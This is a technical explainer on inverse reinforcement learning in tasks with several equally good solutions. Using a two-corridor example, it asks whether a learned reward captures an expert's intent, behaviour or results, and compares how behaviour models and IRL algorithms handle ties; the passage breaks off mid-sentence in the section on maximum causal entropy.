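# Inverse reinforcement learning when several solutions are equally good: does a learned reward capture the expert's intent, behaviour or only results?

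## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover, and what does it mean for a task to have several optima?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an objective from behaviour. An expert, usually a person, performs a task several times, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. A reward function gives a numerical score to each action in each situation. The method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function written by an engineer, and a program then works out how to collect as much reward as possible.

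Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form and proposed using it to learn a skill from an expert or to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it matters little whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones if the goal is only good imitation, but that they must be if the goal is to understand the demonstrator.

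The two differ more when a task has several good solutions and the expert shows only some of them. A commuter who always takes the ring road may prefer it or may never have considered the road through town, and the record of trips would be the same either way.

### States, actions and values

At each moment an agent is in some state (where it stands, say) and takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function r(s, a) scores action a in state s, and the return of a run is the sum of its rewards:

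G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Setting γ = 1 means no discounting, which works when every run ends after a few steps. The agent aims for a high expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the transitions and the policy.

Two more quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value V(s) is the best expected return available from state s onward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then behaving as well as possible. Each determines the other:

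Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)], and V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a,

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the possibilities for it. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher Q-value, and a policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions. Nothing in this definition limits a state to one optimal action. If two actions tie, a policy may take either of them, or mix them in any proportion, and still be optimal.

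### The two-corridor example

An expert walks from an entrance to a goal through one of two corridors, each three steps long. The only choice is which corridor to take at the entrance. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of +10, and there is no discounting, so either route returns −3 + 10 = 7. The expert takes the left corridor in nine runs out of ten, from habit. The expert follows this habit only when the routes are equally good, and would take the right corridor if the left one were longer.

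The learning algorithm is given the step cost and the goal reward. It fits only one number, b, which is an extra reward for entering the left corridor. The true value of b is 0.

At the entrance, Q(left) = 7 + b and Q(right) = 7, so a policy that goes left with probability p has an expected return of 7 + p · b. When b is 0, the expected return is 7 for every p, so always going left, always going right, tossing a coin and the expert's nine-to-one split are all optimal.

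### Why infer a reward and not just copy the policy?

Behaviour cloning, the simpler option, fits a policy directly to the expert's recorded states and actions without learning a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares it with learning a reward, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Cloning teaches the robot to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never reached. A learned reward might instead favour high speed limits and few stop signs, which the robot can use to plan routes anywhere in the city. Copying can also fall short when the robot's body differs from the expert's, because the best policy for a human arm may not be the best one for a robot arm doing the same job.

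Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) repeats in making the case for IRL to a general audience. Economists came to a similar view separately. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers estimated Danish households' preferences over cars to predict the effect of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. Past behaviour alone could not show this effect, because the tax had hardly varied. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

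All of these arguments concern situations outside the demonstrations. On the routes the expert drove, a faithful copy is enough. The case for a learned reward therefore depends on the reward being right where the learner has no demonstrations, and if it includes one of the expert's habits, it will reward that habit there too.

### Many rewards for one policy, many policies for one reward

Reward ambiguity means that several different reward functions explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal and the reward explains any expert's behaviour. Doubling every reward in the two-corridor example, or raising the goal reward from 10 to 12, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats this as a case of partial identifiability, the statistical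 term for when data can narrow down a quantity but not determine it. More demonstrations of the same kind do not remove the ambiguity. The feasible set consists of the rewards that remain possible given the demonstrations and an assumption about how the expert chooses.

Multiple optima is the opposite case, in which several policies maximise one reward function. This can happen even when the reward is unambiguous. If the learner is told that b = 0, the optimal policies still range continuously from always-left to always-right. The reward can also be ambiguous when only one policy is optimal. Always-left is the only optimal policy whether b is 2 or 3, so observing it cannot reveal which value is correct.

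*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by the reward for that pair. When the rewards are fixed, more than one policy may maximise this sum. The same formula can also be solved for rewards that make given frequencies optimal, which yields a set of rewards.

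A problem arises when both happen together. If a different expert goes left in all ten runs, that behaviour is optimal under both b = 0 and b = 2. Always going right is also optimal under b = 0, but not under b = 2. When the learner chooses one reward from the feasible set, it therefore also determines which of the policies it never saw count as optimal.

The learner can err in either direction. Suppose the true penalty for the right corridor is 0 and the learner settles on 2. It will then avoid that corridor for no reason, which doesn't lower its return in this building but may in another. Suppose instead the true penalty is 2, perhaps because the expert dislikes the corridor's wet floor, and the learner settles on 0. It may then take the right corridor, for a return of 7 where the expert would have had 9. The expert would reject this solution, even though the learned reward fits all ten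 demonstrations perfectly.

Kim and colleagues discuss the worst case, a reward that is the same for every state and action. Such a reward lies in the feasible set, but it cannot distinguish the demonstrators' behaviour from plainly worse behaviour. A solver may return it merely because of how it breaks ties among solutions. In the running example, a zero reward would similarly make a corridor of thirty steps as good as one of three. Giving the learner the step cost and the goal reward at the outset rules this out and leaves only b unknown.

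Some ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate observe that if the purpose is to compute an optimal policy, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is good enough. Doubling every reward value keeps those policies the same, but changing b from 0 to 2 does not, because one of the two optimal routes stops being optimal.

One could argue that real tasks almost never have ties. Rawat and Rust note that a single action "generically" attains the highest value in each state, so a mixture of actions is not in general optimal. This is mathematically correct, since a small random change to the rewards removes ties (b = 0.001 is enough). Economists therefore tend to read mixed behaviour as a sign that the expert sees something the observer does not. On that reading, the left corridor was crowded on the tenth day, and the expert made the single best choice every time.

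But people do not choose the rewards for tasks at random. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, note that a mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions that differ in approach, wording or punctuation. An examiner who gives full marks for a complete solution scores them all equally. Such ties arise whenever a reward leaves out some difference between solutions, and a reward for completing the task leaves out most differences. Multiple optima should therefore be common in tasks with a pass mark and rare in tasks where every small difference affects the reward.

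### Three standards of success

Whether a learned reward is any good depends on what it is for, and there are three candidates.

Reproduction means matching the distribution of the expert's actions, or of the states the expert visits. In the example, a learner reproduces the expert if it goes left nine times in ten.

An acceptable solution is a policy that meets the requirements of the task, whether or not it resembles the expert's. Here the requirement is to reach the goal in three steps. Joshi and colleagues adopt a standard of this kind. They require that the learner's expected reward, under the true and unseen reward function, fall short of the demonstrator's by no more than a small ε, but they don't require the learner to match the demonstrator's distribution of answers. They give the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where any complete solution earns the marks, regardless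 of whose prose style it follows.

Intent is the objective that would also produce the expert's choices in settings outside the demonstrations. Of the three, it demands the most of the learned reward. Joshi and colleagues regard recovering the reward as harder than learning a good policy, and as impossible from demonstrations alone. Abbeel and Ng (2004) already separated the two in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, but acknowledged that the algorithm may never recover that reward.

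The table lists four things a learner might take away from the expert's ten runs, to show how the standards differ. The last column gives the average return under the true reward after a builder adds one step to the left corridor, so that left now returns 6 and right still returns 7.

| What the learner ends up with | Reproduction | Acceptable solution | Intent | True return with the longer left corridor |
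|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the nine-to-one split, and no reward | yes | yes | no | 6.1 |
| b = 2, hence always left | no | yes | no | 6 |
| b = 0, with the tie settled to the right | no | yes | yes | 7 |
| b = 0, with the tie settled nine to one | yes | yes | yes | 7 |

Every choice in the original building is equally good, so every row is acceptable there and a performance test cannot distinguish between them. Once the left corridor has four steps, the learner with b = 2 values it at 6 + 2 = 8 and always takes it. The copy takes it nine times in ten, while the expert would never take it.

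A learned reward can capture intent in this sense without the exact value of b. When corridor lengths differ by whole steps, any b between −1 and 1 leads to the expert's choice whenever one route is shorter. A value of 0.5 would lead to the wrong choice only when the routes differ by less than that, for example by a 0.3 penalty for a strip of rough floor.

Whether the habit is part of what the expert wants depends on what the expert would give up to keep it. An expert who would walk a fourth step to stay on the left has a preference that a learner with b = 2 captures, since b is above 1 for that expert. The expert in the example would not take even one extra step, and in that sense b is 0. But the ten recorded runs contain no fourth step, so either kind of expert could have produced them.

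The standards are logically connected in some ways. A program that exactly reproduces an acceptable expert's behaviour is also acceptable, as long as the setting doesn't change. A program that reproduces it only approximately is less certain to be acceptable. Gammelli and colleagues describe how a cloned policy's small errors build up during a run until the robot reaches states that no demonstration covers, where it may do anything. The right reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because a program still has to find a good policy for it.

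### Three assumptions about how the expert chooses

No algorithm can get from behaviour to reward without a model of behaviour, an assumed link between the expert's reward and the expert's actions. Most IRL algorithms, according to Skalse and Abate, use one of three:

- Exact optimality: the expert takes only actions with the highest Q-value, and may divide the choice among tied actions in any way.
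- Soft optimality, or maximum causal entropy: the expert maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness, which makes better actions exponentially more likely and equally good ones equally likely.
- Softmax over optimal Q-values, or Boltzmann rationality: the expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q assumes perfect behaviour afterwards and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

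The choice among these models matters a good deal when the expert faces a tie. A nine-to-one split between equally good routes is consistent with exact optimality, so Skalse and Abate ignore the proportions and record only which actions the expert takes. Both of the other models predict an even split when b is 0, so an algorithm that uses either of them will treat nine left turns in ten as evidence that the left corridor is better. Kim and colleagues criticise fitting rewards by likelihood more generally, because it tends to give more reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, even when its frequency was no sign that it was best.

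## What does a demonstration reveal when another choice would have been just as good?

If an expert always acts optimally, each choice rules out every reward under which another action would have been better, but not those under which another action would have been equally good. Ng and Russell expressed this as a set of inequalities, and a tie occurs when one of them holds with equality.

### When is the expert's policy optimal?

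Ng and Russell's basic condition covers a task with n states and k actions, a reward R(s) that depends only on the state, and an expert who takes one known action in each state. Action labels are arbitrary, so the expert's action can be called a₁ in every state. Oh's university lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the definition of an optimal action.

Start with the value of following the expert. Write V and R as lists with one number per state, and let P₁ be the matrix whose rows hold the probabilities of each next state after a₁. Then V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives

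V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix. Now compare a₁ with another action a in state s. The expert's action is at least as good if

R(s) + γ · P₁(s)V ≥ R(s) + γ · Pₐ(s)V.

The expert collects R(s) either way, so it cancels. Substituting the expression for V leaves Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

This gives n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each state and alternative action. Together they are necessary and sufficient for optimality, because a policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation can improve it.

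The inverse matrix equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, which counts how often the expert will visit each state, with later visits discounted. Each inequality therefore compares following the expert throughout with taking action a once and following the expert from then on. In the two-corridor example, each corridor has two squares before the goal, and b can be placed on the first square of the left corridor. If the expert always goes left, the first plan visits the two left squares and the second visits the two right squares. The step costs and the goal reward cancel, so the inequality reduces to b ≥ 0.

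A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, as does any other constant reward, because every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call the existence of a large set of such solutions "degeneracy" and treat it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

Rewards that are not constant can be just as unhelpful. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes rewards that are positive for the observed action in each state and zero for any other. If the positive reward is always one point, the expert's policy is optimal, since no plan can earn more than one point per step. But this reward only records the expert's behaviour. In the corridor example, it would give a point for turning left and nothing for reaching the goal.

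### Ties lie on the boundary

Each inequality divides the space of possible rewards in half along a surface through the zero reward. The feasible set is where all the permitted halves overlap. In its interior, every inequality is strict and the expert's policy is the only optimal one. On its boundary, at least one inequality holds with equality, so some alternative ties with the expert's action. At the zero reward, all the inequalities hold with equality.

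If all ten runs go left, the feasible set is b ≥ 0, with the true value, b = 0, at its boundary. A thousand more left runs would not shrink this set. A single right run would reduce it to b = 0, because going right is optimal only if 7 ≥ 7 + b, or b ≤ 0. Under exact optimality, then, demonstrations establish the tie only if they include both choices.

That precision depends on the expert never making a mistake. Suppose b is really 2 and the expert turns right once while distracted. The learner will conclude that b = 0. If the expert stands still for one step, no value of b makes that optimal, so the feasible set is empty.

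Ties are also fragile when the learner has to estimate how the environment works. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) distinguish problems in which some reward makes the expert's policy strictly optimal from those in which every suitable reward leaves a tie. For the strict case, they prove that on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples are enough to learn a reward that works under the true transition probabilities, where n is the number of states, k is the number of actions, and β is the margin by which the expert's action beats the alternatives for a reward of fixed overall size. Halving β quadruples the number of samples required, and when β is zero, no finite number is enough.

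Two junctions are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the doors sometimes jam, which adds a step, and the learner estimates each door's jam rate from trials. All the doors really jam equally often, the same b applies at both junctions, and the expert uses both doors at each. In the trials, the left door at the first junction happens to jam 2 percentage points less often than the right, so the two doors tie only if b = −0.02. At the second junction, the left door jams 1 point more often, so they tie only if b = 0.01. No value of b produces both ties, even though the correct value is 0.

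Komanduru and Honorio avoid such cases by assuming a strict margin and building it into their algorithm. Ng and Russell's maximum-margin heuristic similarly favours rewards that separate the expert's policy from the others as widely as possible. This makes the computation stable but relies on the assumption that the expert had a reason for every choice. If all ten runs go left, a learner that requires a margin excludes the true value of b before considering any other evidence.

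A reward that depends only on the state cannot break some ties. If the expert could open the door with either hand, and both lead to the same next state, the reward makes the two choices equally good. Komanduru and Honorio leave such duplicate actions out of their analysis.

### The feasible set under soft optimality

Soft optimality replaces the inequalities with an equation. Its bonus for randomness is λ times the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the expert spreads the choice among actions. The temperature λ sets how much that randomness is worth in units of reward. The best policy is then

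π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q and V include the bonuses still to come, and V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and writing Q(s, a) as r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] gives an expression for the reward. The observer can estimate π from the expert's choices but cannot see V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v of the state can take its place. The feasible set therefore consists of all rewards of the form

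r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Only the first term depends on the expert's choices. It is zero for an action the expert always takes and increasingly negative for rarer ones. The second term, v(s), adds the same amount to every action in state s, so it cannot affect the choice there. The third term reduces the reward for reaching states with a high v. Raising v by one point in a state therefore adds one point to the reward for every action there and subtracts γ points from the reward for reaching it, and these changes cancel after discounting.

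To prove that every v works, Cao and colleagues compare v with the true value function of the resulting reward. In the state where the true value exceeds v by the most, the equations imply that this gap is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the largest gap can't be positive. The same argument shows that the smallest gap can't be negative, so the two functions are identical. The reward has nk unknown numbers and the policy determines n(k − 1) independent ones, so n remain free, and these are the values v(s).

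*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) restates the formula for tasks of fixed length, where γ may equal 1 and v is zero after the last step. The corridor task has a fixed length. For the expert who goes left nine times in ten, with λ = 1, setting v = 0 everywhere gives a reward of log 0.9 (−0.11) for turning left, log 0.1 (−2.30) for turning right, and zero for everything after that, including the goal. Setting v to 9.30 at the entrance and 8 on the first square of each corridor instead gives −1 for turning right, which is the ordinary step cost, and 1.20 for turning left, which is the step cost plus 2.20. With suitable values of v further along, the formula also restores the other step costs and the goal reward of 10.

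Both rewards explain the expert's behaviour perfectly, but only one would be useful in another building. Shehab and colleagues therefore consider recovering just any reward from this set "not particularly meaningful" and look for rewards with a simple structure. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use a central point of the feasible set.

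The two rewards agree on one quantity, the gap between left and right. For any two actions in the same state, the policy equation gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)).

V(s) has dropped out, so the choice of v cannot change this difference. The difference is zero only if the expert takes the two actions equally often. The model has no separate term for habit, convenience or failure to think of the other action, so any inequality in the frequencies becomes a difference in value.

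### One record, two readings

When the learner already has the step cost and the goal reward, the whole difference in value between the corridors is b. A softly optimal expert goes left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−b/λ)), so the estimate is

b = λ log(left runs / right runs).

Nine left runs and one right run at λ = 1 give b = ln 9, or about 2.20. Ten left runs and no right runs give no finite estimate of b, because the ratio of left to right runs has a zero in the denominator. The probability of ten left runs in ten is 0.35 when b = 2.20, 0.94 when b = 5 and 0.9995 when b = 10, and it keeps rising with b without reaching a maximum. Cao and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring every action to have a probability above zero.

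| Ten recorded runs | b under exact optimality | b under soft optimality, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 left | any value of 0 or more | no finite estimate |
| 9 left, 1 right | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 left, 5 right | 0 | 0 |
| 1 left, 9 right | 0 | −2.20 |

In the second row, the habit implies a tie under one model and a preference worth more than two steps under the other.

More data narrows the confidence interval without correcting the soft estimate. With ten runs, a standard 95% interval extends from about 0.13 to 4.26, which at least shows considerable uncertainty. When 900 of 1,000 runs go left, it narrows to between 1.99 and 2.40. This precision is misleading because the interval allows for chance in the sample but not for a mistaken model of behaviour.

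A learner can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a different expert values the left corridor at 2.20 and chooses by softmax. This expert also goes left in nine runs out of ten, but a learner that assumes exact optimality concludes that b = 0. We cannot tell from the original ten runs which learner is wrong, although observations from several environments sometimes reveal it.

The soft estimate also depends on λ, which the runs at this junction do not determine. At λ = 0.1, the same record gives b = 0.22, too little to justify an extra step. An extra step is justified only when λ is above about 0.46, the value at which b equals 1. So even under soft optimality, the conclusion that the expert would walk further to stay on the left depends partly on an assumed value of λ.

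The estimate also depends on the layout. Suppose the left corridor has a pillar in the middle, which the expert can pass on either side with no loss of reward. This extra choice adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the soft value of going left. With λ = 1, the model now predicts two left runs in three when b = 0, and the estimate from nine left runs in ten falls to 1.50. Soft optimality treats actions as equally likely when they have the same soft value, which counts future options as well as reward. Boltzmann rationality uses ordinary Q-values, so it would still predict an even split when b = 0.

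### How Skalse and Abate handle ties

Skalse and Abate define a model of behaviour as a function that assigns one policy to each reward. Soft optimality and Boltzmann rationality fit this definition because each gives a single policy for a given reward. Exact optimality does not, because a tie leaves a range of optimal policies, so the model needs a rule for choosing among them.

Their usual rule is that the agent takes every optimal action with equal probability, which they regard as natural because any mixture of optimal policies is itself optimal. That makes an even mixture well defined, but it gives no reason to think that people choose one. Their theorems require only that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes.

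Even the weaker version changes what the demonstrations reveal. An expert who uses every optimal action but never goes right must consider right worse. Always going left therefore implies that b is strictly above 0, not merely at least 0. This inference is reasonable for an expert who explores, but poor for a commuter who has never thought of the other road.

Alternatively, Skalse and Abate allow the expert to have a fixed tie-breaking rule that the learner does not know, and count a learner as robust only if it would work under every possible rule. They also consider letting the model return the whole set of optimal policies, but find this less satisfactory because a learner normally observes only one of them, unless several agents provide data.

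### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

Suppose first that the learner's model of behaviour is correct and that data are unlimited. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann rationality and soft optimality then leave the same ambiguity about the reward. Two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by two kinds of change. One shifts reward between the present and the future, as v describes. The other redistributes reward among the possible next states without changing the average, such as replacing a certain reward of 1 with a reward of 2 or 0 on a coin toss. Neither affects how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the expert acted, so a learner can rank all policies there correctly, including those the expert never used.

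An exactly optimal expert reveals less. If the expert uses every optimal action, the learner can recover the full set of optimal policies but, except in the smallest problems, not the ranking of the others. If the expert breaks ties in any other way, the learner cannot recover even the set of optimal policies. For example, an expert who always goes left may have a b of 0 or 2, and a rule that picks one value would be wrong for an expert with the other. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no fixed rule for selecting one reward from the feasible set can guarantee the right answer to a question the data cannot settle.

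All three models have problems when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. If the transition probabilities differ at all from those in the demonstrations, then for any true reward, some of the rewards that the learner cannot tell apart are at distance 1 from each other. For example, no demonstration passes through a locked door, so a reward of 100 for reaching the other side fits the demonstrations as well as a reward of zero, but the two can favour different behaviour once the door is unlocked.

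A small change in the discount factor can cause the same problem. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.90, and a learned reward adds 900 for entering the left corridor and a penalty of 1,000 at the next step. Discounting reduces the penalty to 900, so the two cancel. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.89, the penalty is reduced to 890, which leaves a spurious bonus of 10 for going left.

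These results concern what a learner can guarantee without prior knowledge of the reward. The learner in the corridor example already knows the step cost and the goal reward, so the reward it infers cannot contain hidden reward terms of this kind. If its model of the expert's behaviour is also right and the expert sometimes takes each route, it can recover b and use it in a building with different corridors. This depends more on the prior knowledge than on the demonstrations.

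### What happens when the model is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2023) summarise their early results for a general audience in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. They describe exact optimality as highly sensitive to a wrong model of behaviour, Boltzmann rationality as robust to at least moderate errors, and soft optimality as somewhere between the two. The theorem behind the Boltzmann rationality result also shows how much depends on ties between equally good choices.

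According to the theorem, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is certain to find the right set of optimal policies if the expert gives every action some probability and the most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The expert's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as they are less frequent than the optimal actions. However, all the optimal actions in a state must be equally frequent. The guarantee therefore does not cover an expert who splits two optimal actions nine to one, even though that preference is harmless.

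This case reverses the general ranking of the models. From the nine-to-one record, the learner that assumes exact optimality correctly infers b = 0, while the Boltzmann learner, which is ranked as more robust, infers b = 2.20. This is consistent with the general ranking because Skalse and Abate ask whether a model is safe for every possible reward, and a fragile model can still happen to be right about one expert.

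Their criterion is also stricter than some uses require. The learner with b = 2.20 fails the criterion by rejecting the right corridor, although this does not worsen its results in the original building.

In Skalse and Abate's analysis, soft optimality and Boltzmann rationality are both robust to a wrong temperature, because the error multiplies the whole learned reward by a constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This no longer holds when part of the reward is fixed in advance. In the corridor example, the step cost stays at −1, so a wrong temperature rescales only b and changes how many extra steps the left corridor appears to be worth.

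Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can cause very large errors in the learned reward. Their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. But the corridor task is such a case when b is 0, because the entrance offers the only choice and every policy therefore has the same return, as it would under a reward of zero. If the expert goes left in 51 runs out of 100, the soft estimate is 0.04. If the expert goes left in 49, the estimate is −0.04, which reverses the ranking of the policies. In a larger task, a tie at one junction would affect only the choice at that junction.

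### Do real experts fit either assumption?

Skalse and Abate do not expect people to fit the standard models. They cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from those models. They also cite much behavioural research which suggests that people discount the future hyperbolically, with a discount rate that falls as the delay grows. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which they cite too, a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. This is good evidence that the standard models are wrong in general, but Skalse and Abate offer no data on how people choose between equally good actions.

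Soft optimality may be a reasonable description of human caution. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. An ideal planner might choose the faster route, but someone who knows that plans go wrong may well take the direct train. That risk explains why people might avoid plans that depend on perfect execution, but not why they would split their trips evenly between two direct trains that take equally long.

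Ordinary demonstrations cannot settle the matter. If b were known to be 0, nine or more left runs in ten would be fairly strong evidence against an even split, which would produce that result only about 1% of the time. But the learner is trying to find b, and for any split in which both routes appear, some value of b fits perfectly.

A fixed but unknown tie-breaking rule is easier to believe. It covers the commuter with a favourite road, and it fails only if the habit changes or depends on something missing from the state, such as the weather. But the learner can then no longer conclude anything from the proportions at a tie. The nine-to-one record still gives b = 0 if the expert makes no mistakes, but if occasional mistakes are possible, the single run to the right may be one of them.

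A proper test would need options known to be equally good without looking at the expert's choices. Exams provide some, because two complete proofs of a theorem earn the same marks however often students choose each one. If a student proves nine theorems in ten by induction when a direct proof would also have earned full marks, a learner that assumes soft optimality at a temperature of one mark will assign induction an extra 2.20 marks.

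## Which of several equally good solutions do the main algorithms settle on?

The feasible set usually contains many rewards, but a program that has to act needs one policy. Each family of IRL algorithms derives that policy differently, and when several solutions are equally good, the choice of algorithm can affect the result more than the demonstrations do. Given the same ten runs through the two corridors, one learner will always go left, another will choose each corridor with equal probability, and a third will copy the expert's nine-to-one split.

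### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell's maximum-margin method picks the reward under which the expert's action beats the alternatives by the most. It allows only one expert action per state, so if the expert chose left nine times out of ten, the learner would have to treat left as the expert's choice.

In the corridor example, the margin is Q(left) − Q(right) = b. Nothing in the data limits the margin, so maximising it raises b to whatever bound the programmer has set. With a bound of 5, the learner would walk four extra steps to stay on the left. Ng and Russell also subtract a penalty for large rewards. Because the margin and the penalty both grow in proportion to b, b stays at 5 if the penalty is below one point per unit of b and falls to 0 if it is above that.

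Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, requires the expert's route to score higher than every other route, by a larger margin the more the other route differs. Suppose the difference is the number of squares on the expert's route that the other route misses. The right corridor misses two squares, so left must be worth at least 2 more, and the smallest reward that achieves this is b = 2. Two different routes can never tie under this rule. The method works less well when the expert is not optimal, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto.

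### Feature matching guarantees value, not behaviour

Abbeel and Ng, who aimed only to perform as well as the expert, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, w · φ(s), where the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's expected return is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the average discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects. If these amounts are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, the return is too, whatever the weights:

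|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

At the end, a person can test the policies and pick an acceptable one. Alternatively, the program can mix them, drawing one at random at the start of each run, so that the average features match the expert's.

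Abbeel and Ng prove that the search ends after a limited number of rounds and that (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough, where k is the number of features and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The formula does not depend on the number of states. With ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 12,000 demonstrations for a policy whose return is within one point of the expert's, on a scale where the best possible return is 10. Because this is a worst-case guarantee, far fewer may be enough in practice.

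Suppose one feature in the corridor example records entering the left corridor, and the search starts with always going right. The expert's value for this feature is 0.9 higher than the starting policy's, so the first weights reward entering the left corridor, and the best policy for them is always going left. A mixture of 90% always left and 10% always right matches the expert exactly, and the search stops. If the search starts with always going left, the first weights penalise entering the left corridor instead. The final mixture is the same, but whether the weights reward or penalise the left corridor along the way depends only on the starting policy.

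Without the left-corridor feature, every split between the corridors matches the expert, because each route takes three steps and reaches the goal. The algorithm keeps whichever split it happens to find first. The Toronto slides list this as a weakness, since feature matching has "no clear way to handle multiple policies".

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also criticise such methods because they generally fail to recover expert-like policies unless someone designs the features very carefully. That criticism is fair if the aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour. If any acceptable solution will do, leaving out the left-corridor feature gives the learner exactly the freedom the task allows.

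But leaving out the wrong feature can be dangerous. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left (position +1) in half the demonstrations and on the right (position −1) in the other half, and position is the only feature. The driver's average position is 0. A car that drives straight into the obstacle also averages 0, so it matches the expert perfectly on this feature.

The theorem still holds here, because both drivers earn 0 under any reward proportional to position. But the true reward includes a penalty for crashing, which no multiple of the position can express. Abbeel and Ng also cover rewards that the features capture only approximately, and show that the loss is then at most proportional to the largest approximation error. In this example that error is about as large as the crash penalty, so the crash is within the bound. Adding a feature that counts collisions would solve the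 problem, since the expert would score 0 on it and the crashing car would score 1.

### A game that can improve on the expert

Feature matching copies the expert's shortcomings along with everything else. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the programmer knows the sign of every weight. Each feature is one that the expert would like more of, or at least not less, and only the relative importance of the features is unknown. One player chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the policy look as bad as possible beside the expert:

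v = max over π of min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E).

The first player can always copy the expert, so v is never negative. If v is positive, the policy beats the expert by at least v under every permitted set of weights. Syed and Schapire solve the game over many rounds. In each round, the opponent shifts weight towards the features where the policy is doing worst, and the first player responds with the best policy for the new weights.

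Suppose speed is the only feature and the expert stops to tie a shoelace in one run out of ten, for an average of 3.1 steps. Feature matching treats 3.1 as the target and may mix in a slow policy to reach it. The game's solution takes 3 steps every time, which is 0.1 fewer than the expert's average, so v is 0.1. The method also works without an expert, in which case it maximizes the value of the policy's worst feature.

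How the method treats the expert's habit of going left nine times in ten depends on the programmer's list of what is desirable. If only the left corridor is on the list, the learner must go left at least nine times in ten to do as well as the expert, and it may always go left. If both corridors are on the list, the learner must match the nine-to-one split exactly, or it will fall behind the expert on one of them. If neither is, every split is equally good. The method can therefore improve on the expert only in ways the programmer has already declared to be improvements.

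### Maximum causal entropy

Maximum causal entropy IRL adds a rule for choosing among the policies that match the expert's features: take the most random one. Causal entropy measures this randomness by adding up the entropy of the policy's choices at each step, given the state at that moment. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the most popular formulation of IRL. The problem is to

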